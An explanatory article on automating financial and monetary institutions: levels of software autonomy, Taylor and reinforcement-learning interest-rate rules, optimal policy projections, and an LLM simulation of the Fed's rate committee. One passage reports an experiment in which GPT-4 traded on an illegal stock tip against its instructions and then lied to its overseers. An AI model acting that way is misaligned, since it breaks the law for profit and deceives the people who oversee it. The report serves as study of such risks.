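# Automating central banks, treasuries, settlement systems and retail finance

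## What financial and monetary institutions do, and what automating them means

Central banks, treasuries, settlement systems and retail financial firms issue an economy's money, move it between accounts, lend it out, and collect and spend the state's share of it. They adopted computers early, and software has calculated interest and sorted payments for decades. Recent AI systems can also read documents, weigh evidence and act on a general instruction, which raises the question of whether software could do harder jobs, such as setting interest rates, deciding whether a failing bank should get a loan, or turning down a mortgage application. How far automation can go depends on the institution's purpose and on which part of its work the software takes over.

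### Who does what

A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States or the Bank of England, holds accounts for commercial banks. The money in those accounts is called reserves. Banks use reserves to pay one another, and only the central bank can create them. That monopoly lets the central bank set the policy rate, a short-term interest rate it uses to steer inflation and employment. The American policy rate is a target range for the rate on overnight loans of reserves, and the Fed moves it mainly by changing the interest it pays on reserves. A bank that earns 3.65 percent by leaving money at the Fed has little reason to lend it to another bank for less. Remache (2026), in *Monetary Policy Implementation in an Ample Reserves Regime*, judges this method effective when banks hold plenty of reserves. Rates on mortgages and business loans tend to follow the policy rate.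 The Fed's rate committee raised the range to 3.75–4.00 percent on September 16, 2026 and kept it there on October 28 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Congress, not the Fed, sets the Fed's legal objective, which includes stable prices and maximum employment.

Central banks also lend in emergencies. A commercial bank makes loans that run for years but owes its depositors their money on demand, so even a solvent bank cannot repay everybody at once. When too many depositors withdraw their money, the central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to solvent institutions when nobody else will. Many central banks also supervise banks in normal times, checking that they hold enough capital to absorb losses.

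A settlement system carries out the final transfer of money or securities that discharges an obligation. For large payments between banks, the central bank usually runs a real-time gross settlement system (RTGS), such as Fedwire in the United States, CHAPS in Britain or Lynx in Canada, which settles payments one by one, immediately and in full. Most small payments travel in batches. A clearing system adds up what each bank owes the others, and the banks settle only the difference in reserves. In the speech *Talking 'bout next generation*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, counts payments as core central banking because trust in money depends on them.

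A treasury runs the government's finances. It collects taxes, often through a separate revenue agency, and pays pensions, wages and suppliers. When spending exceeds revenue, it borrows the difference, mostly by auctioning bonds. It commonly keeps its account at the central bank, so tax payments reduce commercial banks' reserves and pension payments increase them.

Retail firms such as banks, lenders, card networks and payment apps deal with the public by holding deposits, lending, making payments and giving advice. A customer's balance is a promise by her bank, and she never holds reserves herself.

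### One salary, from employer to shop

Suppose a furniture maker in Leeds owes a carpenter £2,400 for the month, after tax, and the carpenter buys groceries with some of it.

| Step | Who performs it now |
|---|---|
| The furniture maker's manager approves the month's payroll | A person |
| Payroll program works out the pay, withholds income tax and writes a payment file | Software |
| The employer's bank checks the balance and screens the file for fraud | Software; a person if it raises an alert |
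| Clearing system sorts the payments and works out what each bank owes | Software |
| Reserves move between the two banks' accounts at the Bank of England | Software |
| The carpenter's bank credits her account | Software |
| She chooses her groceries and taps her card | A person |
| Her bank scores the payment for fraud and approves it | Software |
| The banks settle, and the shop's account goes up | Software |

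People make two choices in this chain, neither about how the money moves, and otherwise handle exceptions. A step can be fully automatic and still work badly. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes how banks watch for money laundering with fixed rules that trigger alerts, for example on large cash deposits. It is not uncommon for 95 percent or more of those alerts to be false, and launderers stay under the thresholds by splitting a large sum into many small transfers.

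### Goal, judgment, execution

Every financial function involves choosing a goal, judging the situation, and carrying out the decision. The Fed keeps these steps unusually distinct. Congress chose the goal, and the rate committee judged the economy and voted at its March 2026 meeting. The Federal Reserve's *Implementation Note issued March 18, 2026* (2026) separately describes how the decision would be carried out. The Board of Governors kept the interest rate on reserves at 3.65 percent, and the committee directed a trading desk at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to execute the necessary transactions until instructed otherwise.

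This kind of execution is nearly routine. According to the New York Fed's *Open Market Operations During 2025*, the market rate stayed inside the target range all year, even as the committee cut that range three times. This is an excellent record of execution, but it isn't evidence of whether the cuts were wise.

| Function | Choosing the goal | Judging the situation | Carrying out the decision |
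|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy rate | Legislature | Committee weighs forecasts and votes | Central bank changes the interest on reserves and trades |
| Lending in a run | Legislature | Officials assess solvency and collateral | Central bank credits the borrower's account |
| Supervising banks | Legislature and international standards | Examiners study accounts and risks | Supervisor issues orders or fines |
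| Settling payments | Operator's rulebook | Computer checks the payer's balance | Computer moves reserves |
| Taxes and benefits | Legislature | Officials and software assess who owes or qualifies | Treasury or agency collects and pays |
| Government borrowing | Budget law; treasury policy on cost and risk | Debt managers pick maturities and dates | Auction system ranks the bids |
| Retail lending | Firm's board, within the law | Loan officer or scoring model estimates the risk | Bank pays out and collects installments |

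Settlement was easy to automate because its middle column is nearly empty. The computer only checks whether the balance covers the payment. In other functions, most of the difficulty is in that column, and central banks now use AI there. The BIS report lists uses in statistics, economic analysis for monetary policy, oversight of payment systems, and supervision. One program picks out social media messages about prices, sorts them by whether they signal higher inflation, lower inflation or neither, and uses the daily balance between higher and lower to gauge what the public expects.

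Central banks have also automated some of their execution. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* that the Bank of Canada used to receive payments data on hard drives, a transfer that often took one to two weeks. Automated pipelines now load most of the data, though staff still verify it, and a bot files payment and settlement records.

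Legislatures and boards still set the goals, at least on paper, but whatever carries out a vague goal has to fill in the gaps. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot write every contingency into an AI system's reward, so nobody can be sure what the finished system optimizes. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite an experiment with GPT-4, now an old model. The experimenters told it that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal stock tip. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers. Its instructions included both making a profit and obeying the law, and in effect it put profit first.

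### Five levels of automation

Software can work in any layer with more or less autonomy. *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues) distinguishes "copilots", which help central bank staff, from "agents", which can replace them in specific tasks. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) uses a finer scale of autonomy, adapted from earlier work. The scale frames an experiment in which ChatGPT played a bank's cash manager, the employee who decides when payments go out.

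| Level | What the software does | Payment example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Answers queries and raises alerts by simple rules | Reports the bank's balance | Make every decision |
| 2. Assistant | Recommends an action from data | Proposes a transfer of liquidity | Carry out the proposal, or not |
| 3. Operator | Runs a predefined workflow without a human trigger | Routes non-urgent payments | Write the rules |
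| 4. Actor | Adapts its strategy as conditions change | Reorders payment priorities in real time | Set risk limits |
| 5. Agent | Runs the whole process | Manages the day's payments and liquidity together | Oversee it minimally |

The scale ranks systems by their freedom of action, not their intelligence. Banks already process simple, non-urgent payments by fixed rules, so an old program with no AI can be at level 3 while a powerful language model that drafts advice is at level 2. The broader term "AI agent" means an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as paying or trading, without approval of each step, and it already applies at level 4.

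Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a public authority can stop at Level 2, though it looks like the prudent place to stop. They argue that staff come to trust and depend on software that handles routine work well, even though they may not be able to understand how it represents the financial system. When the software then offers a choice between one sensible course and one disastrous one, staff have no grounds for refusing, so its advice effectively becomes the decision. This is a forecast, and they do not point to an authority where it has happened. Whether it comes true depends on whether staff keep another way to check the software's advice. Their proposed remedy, using engines from several vendors trained on different data, would preserve such a check at extra cost.

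### Five tests

Freedom that is harmless in one function can be reckless in another. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. *Is the goal agreed and measurable?* "Settle this payment in full" qualifies. "Keep the financial system stable" does not, because nobody can spell out beforehand what it will require on the day. A measurable goal can fail as well, since firms learn to satisfy the measure. Before the 2008 crisis, as Danielsson and Uthemann note, banks that later failed had reported capital that gave no sign of trouble.

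2. *Does feedback come quickly?* A payment arrives or it doesn't. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a loan was sound. A change in the policy rate can take a year or more to work through to inflation, and by then plenty of other things have moved prices too.

3. *Can errors be reversed?* A bank can refund a mistaken charge. An RTGS payment is final by design, so whoever sent it wrongly has to ask for the money back.

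4. *Are there enough past examples to learn from?* Fraud detectors can train on enormous numbers of payments. A typical OECD country suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, by the count that Danielsson and Uthemann use, and each crisis differs in its details. Only after 2008 did supervisors grasp that subprime mortgages packed into structured credit had been the thing to watch. Old data can also go stale because of the policy itself: people change their behavior in response to a new rule, and the pattern that justified the rule disappears. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Training data that already contain similar policy changes soften the problem, but offer no help with a policy that nobody has tried.

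5. *Does the decision take from some people to give to others?* A higher policy rate hurts borrowers and helps savers. A rescue may put public money behind a bank's creditors. Software could do such a job superbly and the losers could still ask who gave it the right.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for the authorities' own use of AI: data, how often the rules change, clarity of objectives, who has authority, who bears responsibility, and how bad a mistake would be. Fraud checks rate best because data is ample, the rules are stable and mistakes do little harm. Global crises rate worst because there is almost no data, objectives conflict, and responsibility remains unclear even afterwards. These ratings are their judgments, not measurements of any system's performance. The criteria also leave out who gains and who loses, which matters a great deal in lending and benefits.

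### When software is the customer

The carpenter's salary payment had a person near each end. In an economy run largely by AI systems, software would do most of the work and most of the trading, and would act as customer, borrower, trader and employee at financial institutions. No country has such an economy yet, but parts of it are being built.

Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites plans by Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to build payments into AI agents' work and predicts that agents will routinely hold limited spending power. An agent could choose the carpenter's groceries, or compare savings rates every minute and move her deposit for a tiny gain. Banks today rely on customers rarely bothering to switch. If the furniture maker replaced her with software, the table would start with a fee to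 the software's owner instead of her salary.

It is less clear how an AI agent could borrow. A lender wants to know who the applicant is, whether she repaid her last loan and what it can seize if she defaults. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney 2026) observes that existing economic institutions suit agents who have private minds, learn skills instead of copying them, and persist as one person. A program can be copied a thousand times and every copy deleted a day later, so its credit history may describe a borrower that no longer exists. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent of a birth register or company register. They see two solutions. One is to tie each agent to a person or firm that answers for it, and the other is to give agents legal personhood, with assets of their own that a court could seize.

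AI systems already matter as traders. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) writes that automated trading can lower costs and improve liquidity in normal conditions, but he expects trouble under stress, when many systems react in parallel to the same information. The precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, which trading algorithms probably made worse. It wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh.

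The kind of software matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared programs built on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to raise a numerical score) with language models in the same environment. The reinforcement learners coordinated well but were prone to behavior resembling a bank run. The language models did this less often but were harder to predict. Because the experiments used artificial agents, they show that design can matter, but not how often real runs would occur.

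When software does the work of employees at a bank or its supervisor, errors become correlated. Loan officers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while copies of one model all make the same mistakes. If the supervisor buys its analysis from the vendor that serves the banks, it may miss the same problems they do.

All this would happen faster than officials now work. Breeden told a European Central Bank conference in June that keeping a human in the loop for every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic (Seers 2026, for Reuters). In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) suggest that authorities link their own AI systems directly to those of private firms and set up "triggered facilities", emergency support that starts automatically once preset conditions are met. Officials would then use their judgment when writing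 the conditions rather than during the crisis.

Automation might even require central banks to change their goals. Maximum employment is a sensible goal for the Fed while people do the work and employers lay them off when spending falls. If software did most of the work, jobs could disappear in a booming economy, and a lower policy rate might do little to bring them back.

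## Setting interest rates by formula or by trained model

Proposals to automate monetary policy are much older than AI. They would replace discretion, under which officials do whatever looks best at each meeting, with a rule that officials commit to beforehand. Around 1960, Milton Friedman proposed a simple rule under which the stock of money would grow by the same few percent every year, whatever the economy was doing. He argued that monetary policy works after long and variable delays, so a central bank that fights this year's recession can easily feed next year's boom.

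Friedman's case depends on officials getting the timing wrong. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem that remains even if officials are excellent at their jobs. Textbooks later put the argument in the following form. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1 percent, because wages were fixed before prices went up. Officials want inflation on target and output 2 percent above its sustainable level. Their loss is the square of the inflation miss plus the square of the output miss.

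1. The central bank promises to keep inflation on target. Firms and unions believe it and sign wage contracts. If the bank keeps its word, the loss is 0 + 4 = 4.
2. Once the contracts exist, the bank can do better by breaking its word. One point of surprise inflation buys 1 percent more output, and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Firms and unions can do this sum too, so next time they expect one point of extra inflation. The bank's best choice is then 1.5 points, and when they expect 1.5 it is 1.75.
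4. The process stops at 2 points, where a further surprise costs as much as it gains. Everybody expects those 2 points, so output gets no boost, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

The officials made the best available choice at every step and ended up with twice the loss of a bank that could not break its promise. A program that sets the rate could serve as that kind of promise, but only if officials find it hard to override, which is dangerous when the program is wrong. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, objected that the central bankers he knew did not aim for output above the sustainable level, so they would not face the temptation in step 2.

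The US House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 that would have required the Fed to publish a rule for its policy rate, compare it with a reference formula in the bill, and justify the differences. The Fed could have departed from its own rule when markets changed, as long as it promptly explained why. Neither bill became law.

### The Taylor rule

The reference formula came from John Taylor, a Stanford economist who published it in 1993:

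policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Here r* is the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and 2 is the inflation target.

If inflation is 4 percent, the output gap is 1 percent and the neutral rate, r*, is 2 percent, the rule gives an interest rate of 7.5 percent. The neutral rate and inflation add up to 6, inflation being two points above target adds 1, and the output gap adds 0.5. Each further point of inflation would raise the rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just when the central bank wanted to make it more expensive.

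If r* is changed to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the rule gives 6.0 percent. Two economists who disagree about r* by 1.5 percentage points therefore disagree about the policy rate by the same amount, and they can't resolve this by measurement because r* can only be estimated. The House bills fixed r* at 2 percent in their text.

### AI and the neutral rate

Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the neutral interest rate, r*. Mena and Towfighi (2026), in *Trump’s Fed pick says AI could push down interest rates soon*, report Fed governor Michael Barr's case for a rise. Higher productivity makes firms want to invest more, and households that expect to earn more later save less now. Greater demand for funds and a smaller supply push r* up. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, thought AI could hold prices down and so leave room for rate cuts.

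In PYMNTS's *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit*, Lisa Cook, another governor, expects that data-center investment may raise r* at first, and that r* might decline later if inequality widens and consumers spend less. She also warned that unemployment caused by AI may not reflect slack in the economy, which would make the output gap harder to estimate as well.

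The interest rate a Taylor rule gives can depend on whether people expected productivity growth. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued this in May 2026, after American productivity growth had averaged 2.5 percent in 2023–26, against 1.1 percent in 2011–19. People who expect to be richer start spending before the extra goods exist. This raises the neutral interest rate, r*, and a Taylor rule that tracks r* then gives a higher policy rate. Unexpected growth doesn't lead people to spend early, but it lowers costs and inflation, so the same rule gives a lower rate, as Chicago Fed simulations illustrate.

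The evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI raises or lowers the neutral rate, r*. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, found that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI news, which suggests that investors were revising r* down. But market moves around announcements are a noisy guide to a change that might take decades. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, found that data center investment was pushing rates up, that weak housing investment was offsetting this for now, and that there was no clear sign yet of AI lowering inflation. Robeco's *Divergent* cites a poll in which nearly 60 percent of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral rate. A committee can vote on rates without resolving this disagreement, but a formula that uses r* needs a specific value for it.

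### Training a rule by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can be used to search for a better formula instead of assuming one. Hinterlang and Tänzer say they were the first to apply it to the policy rate, in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021), a paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. A program cannot practice on a real economy, so they built a small artificial one.

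1. *Data.* They took quarterly American figures for inflation, the output gap and the policy rate from the third quarter of 1987, when Alan Greenspan became Fed chair, to the second quarter of 2007. They left out the years after the financial crisis, when the Fed was also buying bonds on a large scale.
2. *A fitted economy.* Two equations predict the output gap and inflation from recent values of both and from recent policy rates. One version allows only straight-line relationships. Another uses small neural networks, which can represent curved relationships, and its average squared error was 25 percent lower.
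3. *A loss function.* The loss is 0.5 × (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (output gap)². The program tries to keep it low over time, with an extra penalty for misses of more than two points.
4. *Training.* The program receives inflation and the output gap and sets a policy rate, never below zero. The simulated economy then moves forward one quarter, with random shocks. One neural network estimates the long-run loss that will follow from a given rate, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the rule. Random noise in the rate makes the program try settings that it would otherwise skip. Training covers 500 runs of up to 50 quarters each.
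5. *A replay.* Hinterlang and Tänzer reran 1987–2007 in the artificial economy with the shocks they had estimated for those years, and let each rule set the rate in place of the Fed.

In the neural-network economy, reported losses were more than 35 percent below those of actual Fed policy under the trained linear rules and more than 43 percent below under the nonlinear ones. In the linear economy, the best trained rule improved on the Fed by about 6 percent.

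The table compares the rules that use only current figures. The interest rates come from applying Hinterlang and Tänzer's published coefficients to the worked example, in which inflation is 4 and the gap is 1.

| Rule | Policy rate in the example | Loss, linear economy | Loss, neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Fed policy | – | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 7.5% | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| "Balanced approach" (double weight on the gap) | 8.0% | 2.21 | 1.29 |
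| Linear rule trained in the linear economy | 11.7% | 1.80 | – |
| Linear rule trained in the neural-network economy | 7.0% | – | 1.18 |
| Nonlinear rule trained in the neural-network economy | – | – | 1.04 |

The two trained linear rules are almost five points apart, although they share the same data, training method and loss function. They differ only in the assumed shape of the economy. They also imply very different neutral rates, 4.2 percent and about 1.6 percent, so each rule's coefficients contain an implicit answer to the argument about r*, which training did not settle.

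The Taylor rule scores terribly in the neural-network economy because, when output there is below its sustainable level, a higher policy rate goes with *higher* inflation. The rule raises the rate to fight inflation, inflation rises further, and output sinks. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the 1990s may have produced some of this behavior, because cheaper computers held prices down while the economy recovered. If they are right, the model treats an effect of a technology boom as a general feature of inflation, and an AI boom could distort a model fitted to the 2020s in the same way. The best-scoring nonlinear rule also behaves oddly, setting lower rates when the economy overheats with inflation above target, possibly because training never reached such conditions.

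### A simpler method wins, narrowly

In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) fitted a linear model of the economy to American data for 1955–2025. They used it to compare several learning methods with the Taylor rule and with a policy of never changing the interest rate.

Tabular Q-learning, about the simplest method in the field, performed best. The program divides the states of the economy into 1,512 boxes by inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the policy rate. For each box it keeps a score for each of three moves: cut by half a point, hold, or raise by half a point. After each simulated quarter, it adjusts the score of the move it made toward the sum of that quarter's result and the best score in the economy's new box. It usually picks the move with the highest score.

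Q-learning averaged −615, where zero would be perfect. A deep neural network version scored −681 and the Taylor rule −683. Results varied so much between runs that Wang and colleagues call the size of Q-learning's lead over the runner-up negligible. Leaving the rate unchanged for up to 20 years scored −715, better than two of the learning methods, though barely better than one of them. The penalty for moving the rate was far too small to explain this. The likelier reason is that the fitted economy barely responds to the policy rate. If so, the best score here is weak evidence that a method would set rates well in a real economy.

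Rawat (2026) warns more generally, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign that they have done so, and that small choices in the set-up can decide whether they work at all. In the survey's own simulations, older, exact methods generally matched or beat reinforcement learning on problems small enough for exact methods to solve. A model of the economy with two variables and a few lags may well be small enough.

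### People react to the rule

Every result above was obtained by changing the rule while holding the economy's behavior fixed, so the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in 1976, applies to all of them. Suppose that in past data 90 percent of any overshoot in inflation carried over into the next quarter. That figure reflects what firms and unions believed about the central bank when they set prices and wages. If the bank becomes tougher on inflation and they believe it, perhaps only half of the overshoot will carry over, and a rule tuned to 90 percent will raise rates much too far. If the bank becomes softer, the same rule will raise rates too little.

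Hinterlang and Tänzer accept the point but expect the effect to be minor, because the Fed was already effectively targeting inflation throughout the period they study and they are only replacing one inflation-targeting policy with another. That defense is reasonable for a rule that gives 7.0 percent where Taylor's gives 7.5, but weak for one that gives 11.7.

They also tested the linear rules in 11 standard economic models, most of which include people who look ahead and adjust to the rule. Two trained rules that also use the previous quarter's figures reduced the combined variability of inflation and output by about 20 percent relative to the Taylor rule. The linear rule with the lowest loss in the neural-network economy did 11 percent worse than the Taylor rule. The nonlinear rules, which had produced the 43 percent, couldn't be tested this way because the models require linear rules.

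Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, reports losses 10 to 50 percent below those of standard Taylor rules. The trained program still beat those rules when it could not observe the neutral rate, r*, which is encouraging for anyone worried about relying on that rate. But the people in Flak's simulation form their expectations from the past, so the Lucas critique applies in full. Kydland and Prescott went further, concluding that control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target and the ancestor of reinforcement learning, could not work for economic planning when people have rational expectations. Flak replies that reinforcement learning has succeeded at chess and team video games, where opponents also change their behavior in response to the player. For that to help a central bank, someone has to simulate a public that reacts realistically.

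*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England working paper by Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), reverses the usual roles: the household learns by trial and error, and the central bank follows a fixed rule. The model economy can settle at the inflation target or in a trap with very low inflation. When the central bank raised the interest rate by more than any rise in inflation, the household generally ended up at the target, which supports rules like Taylor's. But the household could also reach outcomes that an older theory of learning rules out, so a rule that looks safe under one account of how people learn may not be safe under another. The household also learned slowly, and sometimes found the best behavior and then drifted away from it. Chen and colleagues deal with this drift by stopping the training early, but a central bank cannot stop the public from learning.

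### Who writes the loss function

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities start using it for control. Money growth became the standard example of Goodhart's law. The Fed began seriously pursuing money targets in 1979. Then new kinds of interest-bearing accounts changed how much money people kept in the bank, for reasons that had little to do with their spending, and by late 1982 the Fed had largely stopped using the targets to set policy. A central bank bound to Friedman's rule would have had to keep targeting money growth.

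A government could exploit an interest-rate formula by lowering measured inflation. Under Taylor's weights, a one-point fall in measured inflation lowers the policy rate by 1.5 points. A government that wanted cheap credit before an election could temporarily cut sales tax or freeze energy prices. A committee would recognize the trick and ignore it, but a formula would lower the rate unless someone had written in an exception beforehand.

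Even with a perfectly reliable inflation figure, policymakers would still have to decide how much inflation matters compared with jobs. Hinterlang and Tänzer put equal weights on inflation and the output gap. They note that equal weights on inflation and unemployment, which would be closer to the Fed's legal objective, would make the weight on the output gap only a quarter as large. By a rough calculation from their published figures, the nonlinear rule's loss under their own weights is about 12 percent below that of the best linear rule in the same economy. When the rules are rescored with the smaller weight, without retraining, the advantage shrinks to about 2 percent.

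Flak's trained program shows how a choice like this can go unannounced. It kept interest rates higher on average than the Taylor rule did and held the economy slightly below its potential, perhaps to guard against an outbreak of inflation. In a real country, some people would lose their jobs as a result. A legislature might accept that tradeoff, but here it came from the program's weights and the simulator, and an official would have had to study the program's behavior to discover it.

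The objective also changes over time. The Fed began targeting *average* inflation in August 2020 and stopped five years later. Each change would have required retraining the rule with a new loss function.

### Optimal policy projections

The method closest to practice is the optimal policy projection, which uses an explicit loss function and recalculates its advice for every new forecast. As Dengler, Gerke and colleagues at the Bundesbank explain, it combines the loss function with a forecast of the economy if interest rates follow some baseline path, usually the one that financial markets expect, and with estimates of how inflation and output respond when the central bank departs from that path.

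In a made-up example with a single period, staff forecast inflation of 3 percent, one point above target, and an output gap of zero. In their model, each extra point on the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points and output by 0.5 percent. If x is the extra tightening in points, the loss with equal weights is (1 − 0.3x)² + (0.5x)², which is smallest at x = 0.88. A committee that gave output half as much weight would tighten by 1.4 points. The members can see exactly how their choice of weights affects inflation and output. A full projection solves the same problem for every quarter of the forecast at once, including rate changes that the bank announces now and makes later.

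Dengler and colleagues applied this method to the euro-area staff forecasts of June 2023, when the European Central Bank was most of the way through raising its rates by 4.5 percentage points. The calculated interest rates for the first quarters were higher than markets expected, because inflation was too high by the loss function's standard.

The method handles the Lucas critique better than a rule trained in an economy whose behavior is held fixed, because its estimated responses include how people react to news of a future rate change before it happens. How well this works depends on the model behind the estimates. The calculation also assumes that effects add up, so that two points of tightening do exactly twice as much as one. It therefore can't represent a government default or a financial crisis, and Dengler and colleagues advise committees to treat the result as one of many inputs.

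## The Federal Reserve's rate committee simulated with language models

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed's rate committee, on which seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks vote. An AI agent run by a language model represented each voter, and the twelve agents discussed the economy and voted on the policy rate. Unlike the trained rules, the program has no loss function to minimize. It estimates the rate that these twelve people would choose, whether or not that rate is a good one.

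### How a simulated meeting runs

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays every member.

1. *Data.* A program collects the economic figures that were public before the meeting, in the versions published at the time, because agencies later revise them. It adds the Fed's last statement, members' recent speeches, a summary of the news and a report on each of the twelve Fed districts.
2. *Personas.* Each agent receives a description of one member's career, concerns, way of speaking and leanings. Hawks lean toward higher rates to fight inflation, doves toward lower rates to protect jobs. Kevin Warsh's persona is a "hawk in dove's clothing", a longtime critic of inflation who now favors cuts.
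3. *Private views.* Each agent names a rate and a confidence score.
4. *Economic round.* The chair describes the main dilemma without naming a rate. The others then give their reading of the economy, junior members first so that senior voices don't anchor them. Nobody mentions a rate.
5. *Policy round.* The chair sums up, and each agent states the rate it now favors.
6. *Proposal and vote.* The chair proposes one rate and may revise it if enough members signal discomfort. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

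A formula controls how far an argument moves a listener. Each agent's view is a bell curve centered on its preferred rate, with a standard deviation of 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), where c is the agent's confidence score as a fraction. The deviation is about 6 basis points at 80 percent confidence and 25 at 50 percent. If a colleague's argument counts as a signal with a deviation of 25 basis points, an agent with 80 percent confidence moves 6 percent of the way toward the colleague's rate, and one with 50 percent confidence moves halfway. The agents usually reported confidence of 80 percent or more, so they were hard to persuade. Kazinnik and Sinclair also tuned the threshold for dissent until simulated members dissented about as often as real ones, in 4 to 8 percent of votes.

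To isolate the effect of discussion, the study feeds the same private views into a Bayesian voting model, in which members revise their views by the rules of probability without talking. The chair proposes the median view, each member accepts it if it is close enough to her own view, and the result is a blend of the proposal and the median. The benchmark is the median outcome of 10,000 random draws per meeting.

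### The backtest

The backtest covers all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. For each one, the simulation starts from the actual rate and statement of the previous meeting, so its errors cannot accumulate. All errors are in basis points.

| Method | Mean error, all meetings | Within 25 points | Mean error, 74 meetings with a change | Right direction, same 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 94.5% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
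| Voting model, no discussion | 7.5 | 91.7% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| "No change" (random walk) | 12.6 | 88.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 29.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because always forecasting "no change" would have been within 25 basis points at 88 percent of meetings. The Fed left the rate alone at 144 of these meetings, and when it did move, it usually moved by 25 basis points. The 74 changes are a better test, and on those the simulation's error was about a third of the random walk's. Its lead over the Taylor rule means less, because that rule was not designed to predict gradual quarter-point steps.

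The voting model did about as well as the full simulation, so almost all of the accuracy comes from the private views that agents form in step 3, before they hear from one another.

The simulation made its largest errors when the Fed changed rates unusually sharply. In March 2020 the Fed cut by a full percentage point to nearly zero, while the simulation cut only to 0.78 percent. The simulation also fell well short of the four 75-basis-point increases of 2022, and its mean error over the 13 meetings of 2022–23 was 22.6 basis points. A program that has learned the committee's usual behavior will understate departures from it, which are often the most important decisions.

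In a harder test, each simulated decision becomes the starting point for the next meeting, so errors can accumulate. Kazinnik and Sinclair showed an earlier version that worked this way in slides for a European Central Bank (ECB) conference in March 2026. Errors jumped whenever the Fed changed course. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a response at the same conference, ECB economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) described accuracy in this test as much lower. The test is closer to real use because a machine that set rates would start each meeting from the results of its own earlier decisions.

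### Did the model remember the answers?

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and include extensive commentary on the Fed. When asked to recall past decisions without any economic data, the model correctly stated the rate change for 97 percent of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair offer two reasons to think that the simulation doesn't draw on this memory. The simulation's mean error was 8.2 points on the 196 meetings before the cutoff and 9.1 on the 22 after it, a difference well within chance. Nine of its ten largest errors were also on meetings whose outcomes the model could recall.

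The second argument is stronger. A program that copied remembered decisions would not have missed the most famous rate cut of the decade by 65 basis points. The model could still have retained vaguer information, such as that 2022 was a year of rapid increases, which would nudge every agent in the right direction.

The comparison of errors is weaker because the later meetings were easier to predict. Over those 22 meetings the Fed lowered its rate by 175 basis points and never raised it, so a forecast of "no change" would have missed by about 8 points on average, compared with about 13 for the earlier meetings. The simulation beat that forecast by roughly 5 points on the earlier meetings, whose outcomes it might have memorized, and lost to it by 1 point on the later ones, whose outcomes it could not have. Memorization is one explanation. Another is that the simulation predicts precise rates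 such as 3.58 percent, which adds a few points to its error whenever the rate doesn't change, as was the case at most of the later meetings. Twenty-two meetings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Forecasts recorded in advance would show whether the program can predict the Fed's decisions, but there are few so far. In April 2026 it predicted a cut that month and an increase in June, and the Fed held rates both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair then corrected the prompts, and the program reproduced both holds, but with the decisions already known. For July they recorded a forecast of 3.58 percent in advance, and the Fed held its range at 3.50–3.75 percent. They have promised to publish a frozen forecast in the week before each later meeting, alongside prediction-market odds.

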